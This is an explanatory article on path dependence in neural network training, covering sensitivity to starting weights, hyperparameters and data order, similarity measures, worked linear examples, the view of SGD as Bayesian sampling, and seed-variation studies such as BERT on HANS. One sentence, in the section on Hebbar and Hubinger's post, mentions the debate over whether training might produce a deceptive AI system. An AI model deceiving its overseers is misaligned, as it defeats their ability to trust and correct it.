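# Senses of path dependence in neural network training: initialisation, hyperparameters and training order

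## What path dependence means when a neural network is trained

Path dependence in neural network training is the sensitivity of the finished network to the details of its training. Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can still give different answers to particular inputs, or compute the same answers in different ways. Researchers use the term for sensitivity to the random numbers from which training starts, to the settings of the training procedure, and to the order in which the network sees its data. Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about the others. How large each sensitivity appears also depends on what a researcher compares, since two networks can be nearly identical by one measure and clearly different by another.

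### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of many simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, given by a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the connection's weight, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the output on. Together, the weights determine what the network computes, such as which animal it names in a photograph. Developers fix the network's layout in advance, and training then finds the weights.

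Training begins from starting values, the initialisation, which a program usually draws at random. The program feeds the network examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. It then works out the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write one such step in a form that amounts to this:

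new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate sets the size of the step, and the slope depends on the current values of all the other weights. In practice, each step uses a small group of examples called a batch. The examples in a batch are usually chosen at random, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. A training run is the whole procedure, from starting weights to finished network.

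Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and the network does not learn. They include the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs, the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). Adam, a common alternative to plain SGD, adjusts the step for each weight based on its recent gradients. A random number generator, which the developer starts from a number called the seed, determines the remaining choices. One seed often fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so a study that changes only the seed usually changes both.

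### The three senses

With the network's layout and its training examples held constant, the finished network is a function of three inputs:

finished network = T(w, h, d)

Here w stands for the starting weights, h for the hyperparameters and d for the order of the data. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use a function of much the same kind. In theirs, a single training step acts again and again on the starting weights, and a noise term collects the batch order, random alterations to the training images and small irregularities in the computer hardware. Changing the hyperparameters changes the function itself. Each sense of path dependence alters one input and leaves the other two alone:

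- Dependence on initialisation is the difference between T(w, h, d) and T(w′, h, d), where w′ is another random draw of starting weights.
- Dependence on hyperparameters is the difference between T(w, h, d) and T(w, h′, d), where h′ is another choice of settings.
- Dependence on order is the difference between T(w, h, d) and T(w, h, d′), where d′ contains the same examples, equally often, in another sequence.

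The order of training examples can matter even when the examples are the same, because the program computes the slope for each step at the current weights. If batch A has already moved the weights, batch B pushes them in a slightly different direction than it would have from the original position. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) write in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* that such updates need not commute, meaning that training on A then B can produce different weights than training on B then A.

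The senses can be hard to separate. Stein and Raidl discuss sensitivity to initialisation mainly as sensitivity to the *distribution* of the initial weights, and cite differences in test error of up to 12% between such distributions. A developer chooses that distribution, so in the scheme above it is a hyperparameter, and only the particular weights drawn from it count as initialisation. Curriculum learning, in which developers present easy examples before hard ones, raises a similar difficulty for order. Many curricula also make some examples more frequent, which changes the mix of data as well as its order.

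Two runs can use different hyperparameters throughout training or only for part of it. The second case is closer to the everyday meaning of "path" because both runs finish under the same conditions. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) gives a small example from direct preference optimisation, a way of adjusting a language model with pairs of better and worse answers. A setting called β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. One group of runs spent 200 steps at β = 0.01, while the other spent 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The first group's average logic score was +0.29 and the second's was −0.12 (five seeds, p = 0.032). A difference that outlasts its cause is called hysteresis. However, the second group also trained for twice as long, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier β.

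The dependence on initialisation varies in size with h, so no single measurement of it holds for every training procedure. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that networks trained by SGD at a deliberately low learning rate remained dependent on their starting weights, while Adam at the same rate removed this dependence more effectively. SGD also removed it when the procedure moved the weights far enough and restrained their growth. A claim that initialisation does not matter is therefore incomplete unless the training procedure is specified.

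The function can also start partway through a run. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines it between any two steps, so several runs with different data orders can continue from the same partly trained network. The starting state may then include more than the weights, because many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. An experimenter has to decide whether each new run keeps these averages or resets them.

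*Mode Dynamics* (2026) uses "path dependence" in a sense that does not fit the scheme, for something that happens within a single run. The effect of a given change to the weights shifts as training proceeds, so a reconstruction from effects measured at the start may be wrong. Because this sense involves only one path, a result about it does not show whether another run would have ended differently.

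### Hebbar and Hubinger's list

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, is the usual reference on path dependence in discussions of AI safety. They wrote it partly because arguments about whether training would produce a deceptive AI system often depend on how path-dependent training is. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to "the details of the training process and training dynamics", which covers all three senses without separating them. They then divide the idea into eight properties, several of which concern circuits (groups of connected neurons that carry out one identifiable part of a task).

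| Property | Question | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | How much do finished networks differ when only the seed changes? | Initialisation and order, mixed |
| B. Sensitivity to small changes in the setup | How alike are the results when two laboratories follow the same broad recipe with different details? | Mainly hyperparameters |
| C. Distinct clusters | Do differing networks fall into a few types, or along a spectrum? | Possible mechanism |
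| D. Stability of clusters | Does a network that enters one type early stay there, even after a nudge? | Possible mechanism |
| E. Predictive power of the half-trained network | Can an inspection midway foretell the result? | Consequence |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | How far does a small early change, such as a few special examples, alter the result? | Order or hyperparameters, depending on the change |
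| G. Survival of circuits | Do circuits learned early last to the end? | Possible mechanism |
| H. Closed-form inductive bias | Can one tell which of two solutions training will favour by looking at the solutions alone? | Consequence of low path dependence |

The three senses require changing an input to training and comparing the results, and only A, B and F describe this. For F, if an experimenter inserts special examples early and compares the result with a run that never had them, the comparison mixes the effect of the examples' content with the effect of their timing. To isolate the effect of order, the second run must receive the same examples late.

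C, D and G describe processes within training that might make it sensitive. Suppose a network can store a fact in either of two places, and whichever circuit forms first removes the pressure to build the other. Small early differences would then decide the outcome, and D and G would explain a high score on A. The post also mentions mechanisms that reduce this sensitivity, such as late transitions resembling grokking, in which a network that has already memorised its examples abruptly learns the general rule and may discard its earlier circuits. E and H concern what an observer could do in each case. Where path dependence is high, a developer can learn something about the final model from a check midway through training, but nobody can tell which of two solutions is more likely without following the training steps that lead to them.

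Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the eight properties are correlated, but say they have no proof. They also reduce the matter to two simpler questions. The first, about consistency between runs, is how well the result of one run predicts the result of another with slightly different settings. The second, about consistency over time, is how well the properties of the half-trained network predict those of the finished one. Placing training procedures on a single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that when one kind of consistency is strong the other is weak, but the post leaves open whether this is true.

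A run's halfway point and a sister run can both be good guides to how the run ends, both be poor ones, or differ. If runs commit early to different solutions and keep them, the halfway point is a good guide and a sister run is a poor one. If every run discards its early circuits and settles late on the same solution, the sister run is the better guide. These two cases give the assumption some appeal. But all runs might also learn the same circuits early and never lose them, which would make both kinds of consistency strong. Or runs might look alike halfway, then reorganise and reach different end states, which would make both weak. When all runs end alike, the half-trained network predicts the result trivially, so the informative test is whether differences between runs at the halfway point match the differences at the end.

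Two readers disagreed in the comments under the post because they used the term in different senses. One imagined a procedure in which all but a vanishing fraction of random starts lead to the same end state, but adding an extra penalty on the weights for a hundred early steps leads to a different one. That reader considered the procedure highly path dependent. The other accepted that such a procedure could exist but would not call it path dependent, since the path makes practically no difference across the procedure's own randomness. Separating the senses resolves most of the disagreement, because the procedure has low dependence on initialisation and high dependence on hyperparameters.

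### Four levels of comparison

All these definitions require a judgement that two finished networks are "different", and researchers make that judgement at four main levels. (Some also compare the weights directly, for example through loss barriers, the rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of weights.)

The coarsest level is loss or accuracy, a single number for each network. The next is the individual prediction, usually measured by prediction disagreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers, whether or not either answer is right. This measure runs from 0 to 1 but stays near 0 for accurate networks, since two networks that are each wrong on 1.5% of inputs can disagree on at most 3%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that two runs with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of inputs on average.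 Two runs with the same seed disagreed on 5.14% when a single weight in one of them was multiplied by 1.001 early in training. So although the three senses have distinct definitions, their effects may be hard to tell apart by size.

The third level is off-distribution behaviour, meaning what a network does with inputs unlike those in its training. Training does not directly constrain this behaviour. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that networks may agree closely on a test set only because the inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences between them.

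The fourth level is the internal representation, the pattern of neuron outputs, or activations, that an input produces in a given layer. Neuron 17 in one network need not correspond to neuron 17 in another, so comparing activations neuron by neuron is useless. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks to avoid this problem. CKA uses the activations that both networks produce for the same inputs. It measures how similar each input's activations are to every other input's within each network, then scores how well the two resulting tables of similarities match. A score of 1 means that the representations are identical up to rotation and overall scale. In a test on ten networks with different initialisations, CKA matched layers to their counterparts in another network 99.3% of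 the time, compared with at most 15.1% for older methods based on canonical correlation.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found, however, that CKA missed changes outside the ten principal components of a representation, the directions in which activations vary most. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA score despite internal differences that matter for some inputs.

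If two networks differ in accuracy on a set of inputs, they must differ in some predictions, and if they differ in predictions, they must also differ internally, if only in the final layer. The reverse does not hold. Two networks with equal accuracy can make errors on different inputs, and two networks with identical predictions on every possible input can still have a CKA below 1. For example, in many networks one can double the output of half the neurons in a layer and halve the weights that receive it. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the similarities that CKA compares.

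Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, gives an example of dependence on training order. Pairs of small networks started from identical weights and learned to read handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then went through the same final phase on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, with both above 97%. At that point the paired networks still disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions, and the CKA similarity between their representations was on average 0.139 below a perfect score. In a longer version with five pairs, the shortfall was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of common training.

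After 10,000 common steps, the two groups averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, which allows a disagreement of at most 2.9%. Mutlu reports 2.7%, close to that maximum. If both figures come from the same test images, the paired networks hardly ever misclassified the same image. The internal difference mattered less in practice than its CKA score might suggest. When Mutlu trained new output layers on the frozen representations with 500 examples per digit, networks with the two training histories reached accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. Mutlu tested the networks only on the kinds of digits that appeared in the final phase, so the experiment does not show how they behave off-distribution, and the CKA scores cannot reliably predict this. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measures of this type sometimes predicted performance on unfamiliar data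 from representations of familiar data, but on one difficult set of networks none of them did better than chance.

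## What theory predicts in cases that can be solved

For a few simple models, one can calculate exactly where training will end and how that endpoint depends on the starting weights, the hyperparameters and the training order. A model with only three weights is enough to show all three kinds of path dependence.

### A model with three weights

The model's output is a weighted sum of three input numbers, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and its weights start at (0, 0, 4). There are two training examples. Example A has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, while example B has input (1, 1, 0) and target 2. The loss on each is half the squared error:

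loss on A = ½(w₁ − 1)²

loss on B = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Neither loss contains w₃, so the slope with respect to w₃ is always zero and gradient descent never changes it. Training that fits both examples ends at (1, 1, 4). If w₃ had started at −4, training would have ended at (1, 1, −4). The two models have the same loss and give the same outputs on both training examples, but for the new input (0, 0, 1) the first outputs 4 and the second outputs −4.

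To see the effect of order, suppose a developer trains on A until its loss is zero and then does the same with B. The first phase takes the first two weights to (1, 0). The output for B is then 1, which is 1 too low. Each step on B changes w₁ and w₂ equally, so the second phase adds 0.5 to each and ends at (1.5, 0.5). The model now outputs 1.5 for A instead of 1. In the opposite order, the first phase ends at (1, 1), which also fits A, so the second phase changes nothing.

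Repetition removes this difference. Further rounds of A then B take the first two weights to (1.25, 0.75), then (1.125, 0.875), halving the distance to (1, 1) each time. The better order also depends on the starting weights, so initialisation and order interact. If w₂ starts at 1 instead of 0, a single round of A then B ends at (1, 1), and B then A ends at (1, 1.5).

Finally, suppose the developer uses weight decay for part of the run. The data don't affect w₃, so decay keeps shrinking it. If the developer switches decay off when w₃ reaches 2, w₃ stays there, while the first two weights return to 1 as training continues. The run ends under the same settings as a run without decay, but its output for (0, 0, 1) is 2 instead of 4, which is a case of hysteresis.

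| Training | Final weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 2) | Output for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cycles of A and B | (1, 1, 4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeated cycles, third weight starting at −4 | (1, 1, −4) | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| A to convergence, then B | (1.5, 0.5, 4) | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| B to convergence, then A | (1, 1, 4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeated cycles, with temporary weight decay | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

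In this model, the effects of the starting weights and of past decay last indefinitely but appear only on new inputs. The effect of training order appears on the training examples and fades as those examples are repeated.

### The effect of swapping two steps

One can also calculate the effect of order for a single pair of steps in any smooth model. Let w be the starting weights, η the step size, and g_A and g_B the gradients of the two losses at w. Let H_A and H_B be the losses' Hessians, the tables of second derivatives that show how fast each slope changes as each weight moves.

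A step on A takes the weights to w − ηg_A. The gradient of B at this new point is no longer g_B. It has changed by roughly H_B times the movement:

gradient of B after a step on A ≈ g_B − ηH_B g_A

The step on B subtracts η times this gradient, so the two steps together lead to

A then B: w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Exchanging the letters gives the other order:

B then A: w − ηg_B − ηg_A + η²H_A g_B

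The terms in η are the same in both, so they cancel when one result is subtracted from the other:

(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The right-hand side is the commutator, or Lie bracket, of the two gradient fields. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that the error in this approximation is at most a constant times η³ if the step is small and the Hessians vary smoothly near the starting point.

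In the three-weight model the Hessians are constant, so the formula is exact. For the first two weights, starting from (0, 0), the gradients are g_A = (−1, 0) and g_B = (−2, −2). H_A has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and every entry of H_B is 1. So H_B g_A = (−1, −1) and H_A g_B = (−2, 0), and their difference is (1, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts a gap of (0.01, −0.01). Computing the steps directly gives the same gap. Stepping on A and then B moves the weights to (0.1, 0) and then (0.29, 0.19), while stepping on B and then A moves them to (0.2, 0.2) and then (0.28, 0.20).

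For any two examples in a linear model with this loss, the commutator simplifies to

(x_A · x_B)(e_A x_B − e_B x_A)

where x is an example's input and e its current error, output minus target. Swapping two examples therefore has no effect if their inputs are perpendicular, and little effect once the model fits both.

A single swap of neighbouring steps has little effect because of the factor η². But exchanging a block of n steps on A with a block of n steps on B takes n² such swaps, so the total effect is roughly proportional to (nη)². Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves this unchanged. That is why the two orders ended 0.5 apart in each weight when the developer trained to convergence on one example at a time. In a random shuffle, A comes before B about as often as after it, so many of the effects can cancel.

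The derivation assumes an optimiser that keeps no record of earlier gradients. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the next one, so the first gradient counts again in the second step. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) confirmed the formula for pairs of plain gradient steps in language models. They note that momentum or AdamW (Adam with weight decay) can add an order effect proportional to η itself. At small step sizes, this effect can be much larger than the commutator.

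### Linear regression in general

The third weight illustrates a general result. In linear regression, the gradient for an example is its error times its input, so every step moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs. Any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all those inputs never changes. When there are more weights than independent examples, such a part always exists, and infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data. If the run ends by fitting all the examples together, gradient descent reaches the setting nearest to its start, so the final weights depend on the initialisation but not on the order of the data.

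How fast the effect of order disappears is a separate question. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied a linear model whose weights start at zero and which trains to convergence on one task after another. Each task is a set of examples, and some setting of the weights fits all the tasks. Training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it. This move is a projection, so it never increases the distance to w*, the smallest weights that fit every task.

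For two tasks in alternation, Evron and colleagues prove that after k phases

squared distance to w* ≤ (cos²θ)^(k−1) × squared length of w*

where θ is the smallest non-zero angle between the directions that the two tasks constrain. In the three-weight example θ is 45°, so cos²θ is ½ and convergence is quick. At 5° it is about 0.992, and the bound takes some 300 cycles to fall by a factor of 100. There is no general limit on how slow convergence can be, because θ can be as small as one likes.

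Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that its maximum is 1. For two alternating tasks, forgetting after k phases is at most about 1/(2e(k − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718, whatever the angle between the tasks. When the tasks are very similar, fitting one nearly fits the other, so the errors are small even if the weights are still far from w*. Models trained in different orders can therefore reach nearly the same loss long before they reach the same weights, and their outputs could still differ on inputs in directions that the tasks barely constrain.

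With three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, worst-case forgetting shrinks at least as fast as T²/√k, where T is the number of tasks. If each phase uses a task picked at random, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of directions that a task constrains. This bound does not grow with the number of tasks. In linear regression, order matters most when each dataset appears only once. No such bound holds in that case, and Evron and colleagues constructed sequences after which the model has lost almost everything it learned from the earlier tasks.

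### Starting scale in diagonal networks

A slightly richer model shows how a hyperparameter can control both the type of solution and its dependence on the starting weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a "diagonal" network, in which each input has its own pair of weights, u and v:

output = Σ βᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

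This is still a linear function of the input, but the coefficients β are no longer the weights themselves. The developer chooses the overall size of the starting weights, α. Both weights of a pair start at the same value, so every coefficient starts at zero and the initial outputs are the same for every α.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that the final solution nevertheless depends on α. If all the weights start at α and training with very small steps fits the data, it does so with the coefficients β that minimise a certain function of β and α. As α grows, this function approaches the sum of the squared coefficients (the squared L2 norm), which favours small coefficients on many inputs. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), which favours using few inputs.

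Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 2. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit it. A very large α leads to the coefficients (0.4, 0.8), and a very small α leads to (0, 1). For the new input (1, 0), the first solution outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0.

Because u and v are squared, the slope for each is proportional to its current size, so small weights grow roughly exponentially. The pair attached to the second input grows at twice the rate of the other pair and fits the example before the other is noticeable. Large weights need only a small relative change to fit the data, so their growth rates hardly vary during training and the coefficients move as they would in ordinary linear regression.

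At large scales, the individual starting weights also affect the solution. If they are unequal, training with large α minimises a weighted L2 norm that penalises inputs with larger starting weights less. Two random draws at the same large scale can therefore end at different solutions. In the limit of small α, these weightings disappear and both draws end at the minimum-L1 solution, so the scale, a hyperparameter, controls how much the draw affects the result. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that in networks with separate input and output weights, an uneven split of the starting size between the two can push training towards the large-scale behaviour. A small α therefore does not guarantee the L1 solution unless it shrinks fast enough relative to the imbalance.

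When the initial weights have a large scale, many deeper networks also behave as if they were linear in their weights, which is called the kernel regime. Training then selects, from the functions that fit the data, the one nearest to the network's starting function, by a measure that the initial weights determine. A random starting function can therefore persist on inputs that the data do not constrain, just as the third weight did. Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments with deep networks that standard starting scales lie right at the edge of this regime. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* also measured a dependence on starting scale in practical image classifiers, though none of these theorems covers them.

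### More than one basin

Linear regression with squared loss has a single connected set of solutions with no ridges between them. A neural network's loss can have several basins, in which case the results above no longer hold in general. A model with a single weight w can illustrate this. Its output is w²x₁ + wx₂, and its only training example has input (1, 0) and target 1. The loss is ½(w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and has a peak between them at w = 0.

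With small steps, a start at 0.1 leads to 1 and a start at −0.1 leads to −1. Both models fit the training example, but for the input (0, 1) one outputs 1 and the other −1. An arbitrarily small change to the start can produce a larger change at the end if it moves the start across the peak, whereas in linear regression the change at the end is never larger than the change to the start.

Timing also matters in a new way. A push of −0.2 at the beginning takes w from 0.1 to −0.1 and changes the result. The same push after w has reached 1 takes it to 0.8, and training then returns it to 1. Repetition erased the effect of an early push in the linear model, but here further training only takes the weight deeper into the basin it has entered. If temporary weight decay halves w and then stops, however, w climbs back to where it was. So the kinds of path dependence that last can differ between a linear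 model and one with several basins.

Solutions in different basins can behave the same way. Without the term wx₂, for example, this model would compute the same function at 1 and at −1.

Real networks also have solutions that fit the training data equally well but perform very differently on new data. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) trained image classifiers from deliberately bad starting weights. Plain SGD still fitted the training data perfectly, but test accuracy was up to 40% worse than from a random start. The gap vanished when the experimenters added data augmentation (random alterations to the images), momentum and an L2 penalty on the weights. The result shows that SGD can reach such solutions, but not that it does so from ordinary random starts.

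The type of noise in training affects whether a network can leave a bad solution. At a point that fits every example exactly, the gradient of every batch is zero, so ordinary SGD does not move the weights. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) used random changes to the labels to keep them moving. One network started from weights that fitted the training data but scored only 48% on test images, because it had first memorised random labels. Training with label noise removed most of the effect of this bad early phase on accuracy, bringing the network within 1% of what ordinary SGD reached from a random start.

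### Training as sampling from a prior

If noise can move a network between basins, training might in the end favour the larger ones wherever it began. An idealised procedure called Langevin dynamics makes this precise. It adds random noise of equal strength in every direction to gradient descent, and in the long run the probability of finding the weights at a given point depends only on the loss there and the strength of the noise, T:

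probability of weights w ∝ exp(−loss(w)/T)

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that, under this procedure, the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to the total probability that the basin contains. Neither the starting weights nor the order of the data affects this distribution. However, the result requires both noise and enough time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training without noise can get stuck in a local minimum, but training at any positive T cannot stay stuck permanently.

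Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that ordinary training produces a similar distribution without needing so much time. They begin with untrained networks. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights happen to compute the function f. This is the prior, and it strongly favours simple functions. Now imagine drawing random weights again and again, and keeping only the networks that fit a training set S. Among those, each function would appear with probability

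P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. This is the Bayesian posterior. Mingard and colleagues compared it with P_SGD(f | S), the share of actual training runs that end at f.

They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a small test set. In the main experiment, networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 images. The test set had 100 images, which allows about 10³⁰ different sets of answers. They trained a network a million times and drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for each of these functions were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples. Other optimisers, network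 designs and datasets gave broadly similar matches. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier reported a similar match for small logical functions.

The proposed explanation is that some functions occupy a region of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than others, so the set of starting points from which training reaches them is probably larger too, even if the two sizes are not exactly proportional. If so, the match between the optimiser's probabilities and the posterior's should weaken when the prior favours particular functions less strongly. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found then made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's.

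The three-weight model gives one exact example of what this argument implies about path dependence. If each starting weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution and training fits both examples, the first two weights always end at 1 and the third keeps its starting value. Keeping only the random draws that already fit both examples would give exactly the same distribution of weights. Gradient descent is therefore a perfect sampler here, even though the third weight in every run depends entirely on initialisation.

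The sampling argument implies that the distribution of results over many runs should be insensitive to hyperparameters and data order, although two seeds can still give different networks. A Bayesian posterior given data A and B is the same whichever comes first. In the three-weight model, training once on A and then on B violates this order independence, because the result no longer fits A.

Hyperparameters also shift the distribution in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, who call these shifts second-order effects. With the Adam optimiser, average error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512, and quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size reduced it to 2.14%. These shifts are tiny compared with the differences in posterior probability among functions that fit the training data, which can span hundreds of orders of magnitude. They therefore matter little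 for explaining why networks generalise at all. They matter more to a developer who wants to know which of two likely solutions a run will produce, because a tenfold change in the solutions' relative probability could reverse which is more likely.

There is also direct evidence against a close match between SGD and random sampling when training data are scarce. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, objected that the approximation to the posterior is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They sampled finite networks instead, drawing random weights until 2,000 networks fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. These networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images. SGD reached 83.6% from one starting distribution but 96.3% from better-scaled ones. In the type of network they used, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant changes no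 classification, so the starting scale doesn't affect random sampling, although it clearly affected SGD.

Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. It estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that reaches very rare combinations by avoiding those it has visited often. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues had also found a closer match between the two methods with more data. But Pakman and colleagues compared accuracies, and two methods can have equal accuracy while tending to find different functions.

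The prior depends on the settings the developer chooses. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) drew random weights at different scales for ten-layer networks. At large scales, some networks entered a "chaotic" regime, where the preference for simple functions was too weak to outweigh the far greater number of complex ones. A developer who changes the starting scale can therefore change the distribution that training is supposed to sample from.

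Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strong claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to reach its final distribution. SGD's noise is also stronger in some directions than in others, which distorts the distribution inside each basin. They prefer a weaker claim, that the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to the prior probability of the region around it. Direct sampling cannot test either claim on a language model. They estimate the chance that random weights would behave like Pythia 31M, a very small trained language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

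*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) describes the late stage of SGD as a modified posterior that accounts for which regions the weights can reach. Under this description, if starting weights or early training confined two runs to different regions, the runs could end with different distributions of solutions even if each sampled its own region almost perfectly.

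## Repeated runs that differ only in their seed

Researchers measure path dependence in practical networks by experiment. In the simplest design, they repeat one training recipe several times, changing only the seed, and measure how much the finished networks differ.

Researchers also need to know this spread to compare training recipes, because a gap between two recipes means little if two runs of the same recipe differ by as much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a report on fine-tuning a language model, calls this spread the noise floor. In that project, training variance was about twice the sampling variance, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of questions.

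Two studies of "pre-pretraining", in which a language model is trained on artificial data before ordinary text, show how much variation between seeds can matter. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated each setup three times with 154-million-parameter models, and the same intervention often helped in some runs and hurt in others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds at 3 billion parameters, and the effect on every category of task had the same sign in all three.

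### What a seed changes

A seed can control the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Bethard (2022) writes in *We need to talk about random seeds* that fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical network, because some software gives different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

The code determines which sources of randomness the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the starting weights and dropout but not the shuffling of the data, so all runs trained on the same batches in the same order. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) deliberately varied only the initialisation in ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter language model.

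More often, one seed changes both initialisation and order, so a large spread could come from either or from their interaction. A small spread suggests that neither matters much, but only for random starting weights and random shuffles. It may not hold for orders such as "all of A, then all of B" and its reverse, which differ much more than two shuffles do. These runs also give no information about hyperparameters. Bethard similarly criticises studies that compare two network designs by varying only the seed, because they sample a small and biased slice of the networks that each design can produce.

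### Equal on the standard test, far apart on another

The best-known early result comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times on the MNLI dataset. Each example has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all began with the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

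On new MNLI examples, every run had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two runs disagreed on 6.9% of the examples on average. Two networks that are each wrong about 16% of the time could disagree on up to 32%, so the runs mostly made the same mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test of whether models rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This works for many MNLI examples but fails when the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

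The seed did not affect every kind of failure. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no run correctly rejected conclusions like "The senators helped the managers" more than 4% of the time. That weakness must come from something the runs shared, such as the training data or the pretrained weights.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that dividing the 100 models by their HANS performance gives almost the same two groups as dividing them by basin. The scores do not form two tight clusters, however. Accuracy over all the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If every run had been at one end or the other, the standard deviation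 would have been about 25 points, so many runs must have fallen in between.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) generalised from cases like this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Developers cannot distinguish these models by ordinary testing, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one they get.

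One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data can only determine this difference, so a β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days fits as well as 0.4 with 5 days. Training returns one of the many pairs that fit, depending on the starting value of D, and the resulting forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D has the same role as the third weight in the linear example above.

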